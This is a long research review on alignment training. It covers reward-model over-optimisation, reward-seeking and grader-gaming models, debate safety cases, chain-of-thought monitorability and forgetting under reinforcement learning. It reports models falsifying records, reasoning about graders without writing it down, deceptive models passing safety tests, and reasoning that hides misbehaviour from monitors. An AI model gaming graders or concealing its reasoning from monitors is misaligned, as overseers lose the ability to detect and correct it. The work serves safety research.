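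These experiments are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model more reward-seeking, but they do not refute Turner's narrower claim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They did not give the models a chance to raise the reward signal without pleasing a grader. The effect also varied between tasks and was smaller or uncertain in some realistic coding tests.

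The o3 versions tested had no safety training, so the 87% does not describe the model OpenAI released. Between the late version and the released one, the rate of falsifying records in one test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and visible reasoning about graders in that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI does not know whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. In a test where the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

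Evidence also suggests that models reason about graders without writing it down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward during training fell. At least some of this model's reward therefore depended on keeping track of the grader.

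## When is it sound to reason from an objective's best solution?

A forecast based on an objective's best solution can be wrong about one training run but right about what more training would produce. For example, a predicted exploit might appear only in a longer run. Such forecasts should therefore be most accurate when optimisation is strong, and researchers have measured this with reward models.

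### A proxy under increasing pressure

Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from the reward model. The score is a measurable proxy for what people want.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when the optimisation goes too far. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

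The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is called over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An over-optimised model has become better at getting a high proxy reward, even on new examples, but the proxy is not what people want.

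Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new answers have become. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold reward was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the whole curve. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

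| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |

With these values, the gain would disappear at about 200 billion samples per question. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results of tests up to n = 60,000.

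Someone who knew only that the proxy's best-scoring answers are bad would have been right about the far end of this curve. But the answers at n = 1,000 are close to the best the method can produce, and nobody could use the proxy's optimum to work out where the curve peaks. The peak's position depends on α and β, which Gao and colleagues had to estimate from experiments.

The amount of optimisation is also hard to compare between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

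Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model near its starting point. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues instead found that, at a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, so it had an effect like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

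### Why the true reward falls, and when it doesn't

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. Selecting harder for the proxy then still raises the true reward, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

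*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Errors in a proxy matter when they favour the answers that optimisation finds.

Two other studies show how varied the curves can be. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions with a list of grading criteria as its reward. Its score on an outside test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points over a whole run, as its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy at three early checkpoints was 50%, 44% and 33%, while its KL divergence was still below 0.01. Those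 figures come from only 84 questions, but they suggest that a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for over-optimisation of proxy rewards in small artificial environments where they could compute the true reward exactly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their proxies ranged from nearly perfect to almost unrelated to the true reward, so this percentage depends on the mix of proxies they tested and doesn't estimate the risk in practice.

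Their explanation represents each policy, a rule for choosing actions, as a point determined by how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function rises fastest in one fixed direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch raises both rewards, but a later stretch can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

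This leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's, and training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. In the worst case the true reward's direction is φ + θ away from the movement, and the true reward falls once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when

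cos φ < sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, this means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It also needs a bound on θ. Developers can't get this bound from the proxy, so they need another source, such as expert judgements of some of the behaviour. If their bound is too small, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule.

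### How much optimisation can a proxy support?

Better proxies allow more optimisation, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward in a model where the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit. Doubling the useful K requires roughly squaring M.

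They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The highest gain over all values of n closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

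The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimising this proxy can stop increasing the true reward but cannot reduce it on average. The fall comes from the ways real reward models differ from this ideal proxy.

Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small models. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best. Over-optimisation shrank, but some remained after the fourth round in every design they tried, and most designs improved little after the third. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise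 and fall in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Time can protect against some errors in a proxy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared training on a proxy with training on the true reward, when the two differ only on answers that are improbable at the start. In a simplified model, the two runs stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the initial probability of those answers is at most

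2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error in the reward and B limits the size of the numbers that describe each answer. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the probability must be below about one in a million for T = 1, and below one in 24 billion for T = 2. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so larger probabilities may be harmless too. But its protection always has a time limit, and an argument that an error is too rare to matter has to say how long training will last.

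### Rejecting a scheme because it could fail

Paul Christiano's approach to alignment research avoids depending on forecasts of how training will go. Given a proposed training scheme, he looks for a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous model. If there is one, the scheme needs changing, even if the story is not the most likely outcome. Researchers do not understand training well enough to count on its dynamics to be favourable, and experiments on present models may not show how later ones will behave.

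This method would have rejected BYOL, since it is easy to describe the constant encoder that gets a perfect score on BYOL's loss. That would have been a mistake, because trying BYOL took only some computing time and a collapsed encoder is easy to spot. When failure would be very harmful, a plausible account of how a scheme could fail is a good reason to withhold approval, though it is not evidence that failure is likely. For example, if a failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success would do good, the scheme is worth using only if its chance of failure is below about one in 1,000.

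Evan Hubinger's 2021 post *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, based on work with Christiano, applies the method to a model that learns to answer questions from human examples. The model could answer honestly, by translating the information it has into words, or it could predict what a person would say. Both approaches fit the examples perfectly if the people who wrote them made no mistakes, but they give different answers to questions that people get wrong.

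Hubinger assumes that training finds a zero-loss model and favours simple ones. A model that mimics human answers may be simpler than one that answers honestly, because it only has to look up an answer in its model of a person. A defender proposes a change to training that would make the honest model simpler, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that is simpler still.

Christiano had proposed a network with two outputs, one honest and one imitating a person, and a requirement that they agree. One part of the network is chosen first and leaves a gap where the model of a person should go. The requirement then narrows down what can fill the gap, so the network needs less additional information to specify it. In a later version, the outputs have to agree only on questions that the person should understand. Hubinger's reply to a comment reduces the contest to one comparison. The honest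 model wins if

information saved by the requirement > information needed for honest translation + information needed to check understanding

In one of the attacker's several answers, which Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains", the network models a person who understands nothing. The check then fails for every question, so the outputs never have to agree. Like a constant encoder, this network meets the requirement without doing what the designers wanted. Hubinger considers the problem basically fatal to that version.

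In another attack, the network models people who never let some complicated event happen, so that the world is simpler and agreement is easier. Christiano proposed a stop-gradient on the honest output during the agreement test, which would remove the incentive to simplify the world. He thought this made the scheme much more likely to work but felt very uneasy about it, because "it makes it harder to reason about the algorithm globally".

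Hubinger tried to restore that global view by describing a random procedure that would favour the same models. The procedure gave the honest model about a twofold advantage against this attack. But one of its steps is probably impossible with neural networks, and Hubinger had no strong justification for expecting an ordinary stop-gradient to have the same effect. The later proof by Ponce and colleagues concerns other losses, but it makes the unease look reasonable, because training with a stop-gradient may have no overall objective.

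### The exchange about collapse

In the comments under Hubinger's post, one commenter suggested that the agreement requirement might force the two outputs to have identical parameters. Another, hogwash9, whose side of the exchange is in *All of hogwash9's Comments + Replies*, compared this with contrastive learning, a kind of self-supervised learning in which two networks learn to agree. hogwash9 wrote that researchers in that field had studied "collapsed" solutions but found them rare in practice. Still, hogwash9 had some sympathy with looking for alternatives and had considered adding a term that would make the model reconstruct objective facts.

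Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked whether the negative examples in contrastive learning, the pairs that the loss pushes apart, prevent collapsed solutions. hogwash9 agreed that they help but pointed to BYOL, which has none, though it might not count as contrastive. Shah replied from memory that BYOL predicts the output of an older version of its encoder. He argued that if the first encoder has not collapsed, the later ones won't either. His main point was that BYOL avoids collapse for specific algorithmic reasons, not because neural networks generally tend to avoid it.

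Shah was right about the main point, since SimSiam collapses without its stop-gradient. But an older encoder and a good start are not enough to prevent collapse, because BYOL had both when it failed without its predictor. SimSiam avoids collapse without an older encoder, so one isn't necessary either.

hogwash9 also described collapse as both networks learning the same mapping. But SimSiam uses the same encoder on both sides by design and does not collapse, so the analogy with two identical answer heads is weaker than it looked.

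### Developers choose the procedure

The remark that collapse is rare in practice is also weak because researchers mostly publish and reuse systems that work. If only 5% of the training procedures that someone might try avoid collapse, a group that tries 50 independent ones still has a 92% chance of finding at least one that avoids it. That success would be weak evidence that a procedure picked without testing would avoid collapse too.

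The ablations of BYOL and SimSiam suggest that such a search was necessary, because the encoders often failed when one part was missing. Researchers kept the combinations that did well on labelled test pictures, which the loss never used. So although training did not find the best solution of the loss, the developers were searching for the best result on this test, and BYOL scored well on it. Someone who knew what the developers were testing for could have predicted a useful encoder without knowing why the updates led to one.

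Developers also search for alignment training procedures that work. They compare reward models, data and stopping times, and drop procedures whose models lie or cheat in tests. BYOL is therefore a fairer comparison than it would be if companies used the first procedure they thought of. But the reply holds only to the extent that these tests can detect the failure developers fear.

Any test of accuracy will expose a collapsed encoder. Developers of language models can observe answers, written reasoning and some internal activity, but not behaviour in situations they have not tested, and a deceptive model may behave well whenever its input looks like a test. Suppose 10% of candidate training recipes produce honest models, which always pass, and the rest produce deceptive ones. If 1% of the deceptive models pass, about 92% of the models that pass are honest. If 90% of the deceptive models pass,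 only about 11% of the models that pass are honest, barely more than the 10% before testing.

Rare failures are a problem even without deception. A model that behaves well in 3,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate passes them all about 5% of the time. Over a billion uses, that rate would produce about a million failures.

Searching over training recipes can also over-optimise for the safety test. Trying 1,000 recipes and keeping the one with the best safety score is best-of-n sampling against a proxy. If some recipes mainly teach models to appear safe on the test, a wider search is more likely to find them. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of the search, but a held-out test will miss the same problems if it measures the same signs.

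### Honesty as the best strategy in a debate

The debate proposal of Buhl and colleagues, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, relies on honesty being the equilibrium strategy. Their safety case concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It rests on four claims:

1. The system has become good at the debate game, so training has come close to an equilibrium.
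2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It does not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

Training does not always approach an equilibrium, even in a very simple game. Let x and y be two players' strategies, and let one player receive xy and the other −xy. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If both follow their own gradients at the same time, with step size η, the updates are

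x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx

Training can move away from an equilibrium even in a simple game where one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so they circle the equilibrium and move away from it. With η = 0.1, they are about 12 times as far away after 500 steps. Other update rules do converge in this game, and a real debate between AI systems is much more complicated. But the example shows that a proof that honesty is the equilibrium strategy in debate doesn't establish that a given training method will reach it. Many guarantees for games where one side's gain is the other's loss also apply only to the average of the strategies used during training, while a developer would normally deploy the last one.

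Getting close to an equilibrium may not be enough either. Suppose that lying about a question lowers a debater's expected reward by δ, and that the debater's expected reward is within ε of the highest it could get against its opponent. If it lies about a share q of the questions, it would gain qδ by becoming honest, so q can be at most ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, it lies about at most 5% of questions. But if a lie is so hard to expose that δ is only 0.01, it could lie about every question. The second claim therefore needs evidence that opponents and judges catch lies reliably, including in long arguments where a mistake is hard to locate.

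Training may also explore too little. A debater might never try a dishonest argument that would win, or might deliberately avoid strategies that training would reinforce. The case therefore needs guarantees that training explores enough. A developer could test for missed strategies by freezing the trained debater and training a new opponent to beat it. If the opponent finds a better strategy, the debater was not at an equilibrium, but if it finds none, that is reassuring only to the extent that the opponent's own training explores well.

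Buhl and colleagues propose two safeguards rather than assume that the optimum solves all these problems. They would continue training while the system is in use, so that new dishonest strategies lose reward when they appear, and they would use the system only where no single error is disastrous. Someone who doubts that training produces a reward-seeker, because it may never reach the reward's optimum, should also ask for evidence that debate training reaches its optimum. The safety case needs stronger evidence than the warning does, since a developer who relies on debate has to show that training reached a good solution, while someone giving a warning only has to show a plausible route to a bad one.

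## Which safety properties of AI systems depend on how training proceeds?

In the debate proposal, the reward is at least designed to favour honesty. Developers also rely on good properties that no part of the objective asks for. A safety property depends on how training proceeds if it meets two conditions:

1. Some model without the property would score at least as well on the objective.
2. Training on the same objective could remove the property if it started from a different model, ran for longer or used a larger network.

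Suppose a company takes a chatbot that refuses to help with crimes and trains it further on chemistry homework, rewarding right answers. The homework doesn't test the refusals, so a model that had lost them could earn the same reward. If the chatbot still refuses afterwards, that is because the training happened not to change this behavior. Similarly, a model may avoid cheating only because it never came across the exploit during training.

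A property like this can be real, as SimSiam's useful encoders were. But the objective gives developers no reason to expect it in their next model, so they need other evidence.

### Reasoning that people can read

Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, often another language model, can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

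*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought can be informative. Models often write out their reasoning by habit, and on hard tasks they have to.

The second reason comes from the Transformer, the standard design for language models. The network produces each word in one pass through its layers, and information in that pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To use a higher layer's result in a lower layer, the model must write it out as text and read it back. A network with 60 layers can therefore do about 60 sequential steps per word, so a calculation that needs 6,000 sequential steps takes at least 100 words of writing.

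A hard task forces the model to write something, but the text doesn't have to be in English. The model writes in English because it learned to predict human text before reinforcement learning, and it keeps using words roughly as people do.

When developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, the reward typically depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't require the model's reasoning to be readable. A model could replace every English word in its reasoning with another word according to a fixed code. If it read the code as easily as English, it would give the same answers and earn the same reward. Training probably won't jump to such a code, because a model that wrote coded words before it could read them would do worse. But the reward doesn't correct small drifts away from English that leave the answers right, and these drifts can add up.

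### What erodes readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which models could lose readable reasoning:

- Longer reinforcement learning on final answers makes human text a smaller part of what shaped the model.
- Developers may reward or penalise the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite.
- Pressure on the final answers can spread to the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.
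- New architectures may let a model do more steps without writing anything.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds a fifth, a reward that does not match what the developers want. It also cites accidents in which the material a grader scored included the reasoning.

In 2025, claims about how training affects chain-of-thought monitorability were mostly predictions. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Some architecture changes raised the first ability, as did lower perplexity in the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). Reinforcement learning and training on text written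 by other models could raise the second. Wang and colleagues call both measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

A base model's perplexity is e raised to its loss, where the loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the words of a text, so lowering one lowers the other. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. Readable reasoning therefore seems to become less necessary as developers succeed at their original objective of lowering the loss. The correlation doesn't show that lower perplexity is the cause, since better models differ in many ways at once, but the forecast is much the same for a developer who plans to keep lowering the loss.

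The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. Larger models had more control, but models with more post-training had less. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the tasks and rewards used in training. In that case, knowing the amount of reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict whether control will rise or fall.

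AISI tests models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier.

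Suppose a safety argument assumes that any dangerous plan needs as much reasoning as a student does in an hour of mathematics. The assumption had a tenfold margin with the earlier models, but only a 1.5-fold margin with GPT-6 Astra. These numbers come from competition problems and don't transfer directly to planning an attack. Even so, a margin that shrinks this fast is a poor basis for a claim about the next model.

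*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that keeping a model's reasoning readable may require interventions during training, and that developers also have to measure which dangerous things the model can do without that reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks successful monitoring into a sequence of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest condition to fail in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability declines during training. As with DINOv3's patch encodings, this works only if someone measures the property while the model still has it.

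### RL's Razor

A model that stays close to its starting point during training will tend to keep the original model's readable reasoning, its refusals and much else. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to keep models close to their starting point even when the objective doesn't require it.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for departing from the starting model. They then tested how much each model had forgotten, using six unrelated benchmarks for the language model and other tasks for the robot.

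Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. Comparing a single run of each method would have been unfair, because a low learning rate reduces both learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

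To find out why, the researchers built a smaller problem. They trained a three-layer network to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so, as with language, there were many correct answers. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot.

The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted the forgetting well. A simple curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both training methods together, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, still a strong relationship but one that leaves more room for other causes.

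Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in being on-policy, which means the model learns from answers it has just generated, and in pushing the model away from wrong answers. The first experiment tested all four combinations of these features on the science questions. The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting whether or not they used wrong answers, and the other two caused more. In the second experiment, on the digit problem, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the starting network's own outputs and trained the network to imitate them. This network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, and the amount depends on how far the supplied answers are from the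 model's own outputs.

### Which right answer does training prefer?

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B. The starting model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%. Every model in the last three rows of this table gets full reward.

| Model | A | B | Wrong | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
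| Keeps the ratio of A to B | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Always answers B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

The model that keeps the ratio is the closest to the starting model of all those that are always right. One can reach it by sampling answers from the starting model, throwing away the wrong ones and fitting the model to the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that all happen to be B leads instead to the model in the last row.

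Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully rewarded model if the reward is 0 or 1 and the set of models the network can represent has a suitable shape. But their proof treats training as repeated filtering and refitting, which differs slightly from an ordinary policy gradient. If each answer has its own parameter, the more common of two equally rewarded answers gets larger updates, as Geodesic's equations showed, so A's lead over B grows. By the time this model is right 99% of the time, about 97% of its right answers are A, up from 80%. Its KL divergence is 0.76, although 0.64 would have been enough for that accuracy. With unlimited training, it would always answer A.

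The preference for nearby solutions remains after this correction, since 0.76 is still far below 2.30. However, a model can stay close on average and still lose rare behaviour such as answer B. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) documents models losing the ability to solve problems they could solve earlier in the same reinforcement learning run. Models that trained again on their own past successes could still find more of these solutions when allowed many attempts.

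The theorem also concerns a different KL divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting in the experiments. The theorem's version averages over the trained model's answers, while the other averages over the starting model's answers. The difference hardly matters in the digit problem, where the first version explained 93% of the variation in forgetting and the second 96%. Nobody has shown that the two agree as closely in large models.

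### Later tests of the claim

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference between the methods in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic and measured how much their average performance fell on other tasks, including two safety datasets. In the two larger models, it fell by 5.6 to 38.5 percentage points after training to imitate a stronger model's answers, and by at most 3.4 points after reinforcement learning with GRPO. These figures average over all the other tasks, so they don't isolate the effect on safety behaviour.

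One of their results fits the theory badly. They also trained models to imitate correct answers that the starting model had written, which is the filtering procedure from the example. Under the theory, this should lead to the closest solution and very little forgetting, but these models forgot much more than those trained by reinforcement learning. A possible reason is that a fixed set of sampled answers represents only part of what the model might say, and repeated training fits the model to that sample. When the researchers collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

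How much a model forgets also depends on the model it starts from. Chen and colleagues used bell curves to simulate a model moving from old knowledge to a new task. With a single curve, the on-policy method lost more of the old knowledge than imitation did, 0.70 against 0.64 on their scale. With two curves, one for the old knowledge and one free to move, the on-policy method left the old one almost intact, while imitation lost 0.12. They think real language models are more like the second case. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result, that on-policy updates barely disturb old behaviour when it is well separated from the new. But the target in that analysis includes the old behaviour, so part of the result comes from the objective.

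The most direct challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that earlier studies had used old benchmarks, which the models might already have seen during pretraining and would therefore retain easily. They took models that handle both pictures and text and trained them on five recent tasks, one after another. The table shows average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version. GSPO is a relative of GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own method.

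| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but still a fair amount. Plain GRPO lost 11 points and GSPO lost 14, and GRPO lost more than 6 even with the KL penalty. Accuracy on eleven other benchmarks also fell, from 59.5% before training to 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues' results after one new task therefore guarantee little about a model trained on many tasks in turn.

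Staying close to the starting model is also useful only to the extent that the starting model is safe, and even a small change can be harmful. In the experiments with bad medical advice, the broadly misaligned solution fitted the data with a smaller change to the model than the narrow one did. A developer who relied on training to prefer small changes would have got the broadly misaligned model.

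### Adding a penalty for departure

The KL penalty that developers use against over-optimisation also puts closeness into the objective, which becomes

average reward − β · (KL divergence from the starting model)

The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.05, this factor is e^20, or about 485 million, for each right answer in the example. The model is therefore almost always right, and A remains four times as likely as B.

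With the penalty, the two models no longer tie. The model that keeps the ratio scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.69 = 0.965, and the model that always answers B scores 0.885. The objective now favors closeness, but only weakly. If a flaw in the grader gave B 0.2 more reward than A, always answering B would score higher than keeping the ratio.

In practice, the penalty often makes little difference. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. One reason, according to Luo and colleagues, is that the usual penalty compares the models on questions from the new task, while forgetting happens on old tasks. A model can answer every chemistry question much as before and still respond differently to a request for help with a crime. In their tests, the penalty slowed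 learning without reliably improving retention, although it did help the model in the table.

They prove that a different penalty would work. If an answer has H words, the old task's reward varies by at most B, and D is the average KL divergence per word on the old task, then the average reward on that task changes by at most

B · √(HD/2)

For answers of 1,000 words and B = 1, D must be below 0.00002 to keep the change below 0.1, so the guarantee is hard to achieve for long answers. It also requires data from the old task, which developers may no longer have. CPO therefore penalises movement in the parameters that changed most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO, so the choice of parameters matters.

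### How to test whether a property will last

The most direct test is to remove one ingredient at a time. Shenfeld and colleagues' four combinations showed that on-policy answers mattered and wrong answers did not. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does something similar with architecture, varying the number of times a model sends information through the same layers before it writes a word. In the earlier example, four loops would cut the minimum writing for 6,000 steps from 100 words to 25. Across eight tasks, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in task success or reasoning length, which would have been simpler explanations. With only 32 comparisons, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

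A property that holds in every such test at one model size may still fail at another, as happened when SimSiam collapsed in smaller networks. Developers should also vary the scale and length of training, and measure the property throughout training, not just at the end. Both cases in this section changed under this test. Unwritten reasoning grew from 6 to 40 minutes between models, and forgetting that looked negligible after one task was substantial after five.

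These measurements require a metric other than the loss. For monitoring, OpenAI uses a score called g-mean², which is the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of acceptable behaviour that it lets through. If 1% of a model's actions are bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero. A monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.855. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets behind the score, and code to compute it, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others can track it. The original study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that asking a model follow-up questions about its reasoning improves monitoring.

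Theory can sometimes identify a quantity that training leaves unchanged. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies a simple linear model in which several answers mean the same thing but differ in style. If these answers start out equally likely, exact policy-gradient updates keep them equally likely, which protects what the model learned earlier. Training the model to imitate answers in one style breaks this equality and can shift the boundary between meanings.

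The conditions on such a result are as important as the result. In the example with answers A and B, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to

(probability of A − probability of B) × (probability of a wrong answer)

If A and B are equally likely, the formula gives zero and they stay equally likely. But real training uses a random sample of answers, which soon makes one slightly more likely, and under the formula that lead then grows. So a conserved quantity is reassuring only if small violations of it stay small, which they don't here.

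### Training for the property itself

Developers can add an important property to the objective, as SIGReg does for the spread of encodings. Doing this with readable reasoning can destroy its usefulness for monitoring. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds signs of misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving without writing about it. The score improves either way, so the developers can no longer use the monitor to tell which has happened. Korbak and colleagues warn that any direct supervision of the reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, although they think some forms could improve alignment enough to justify this.

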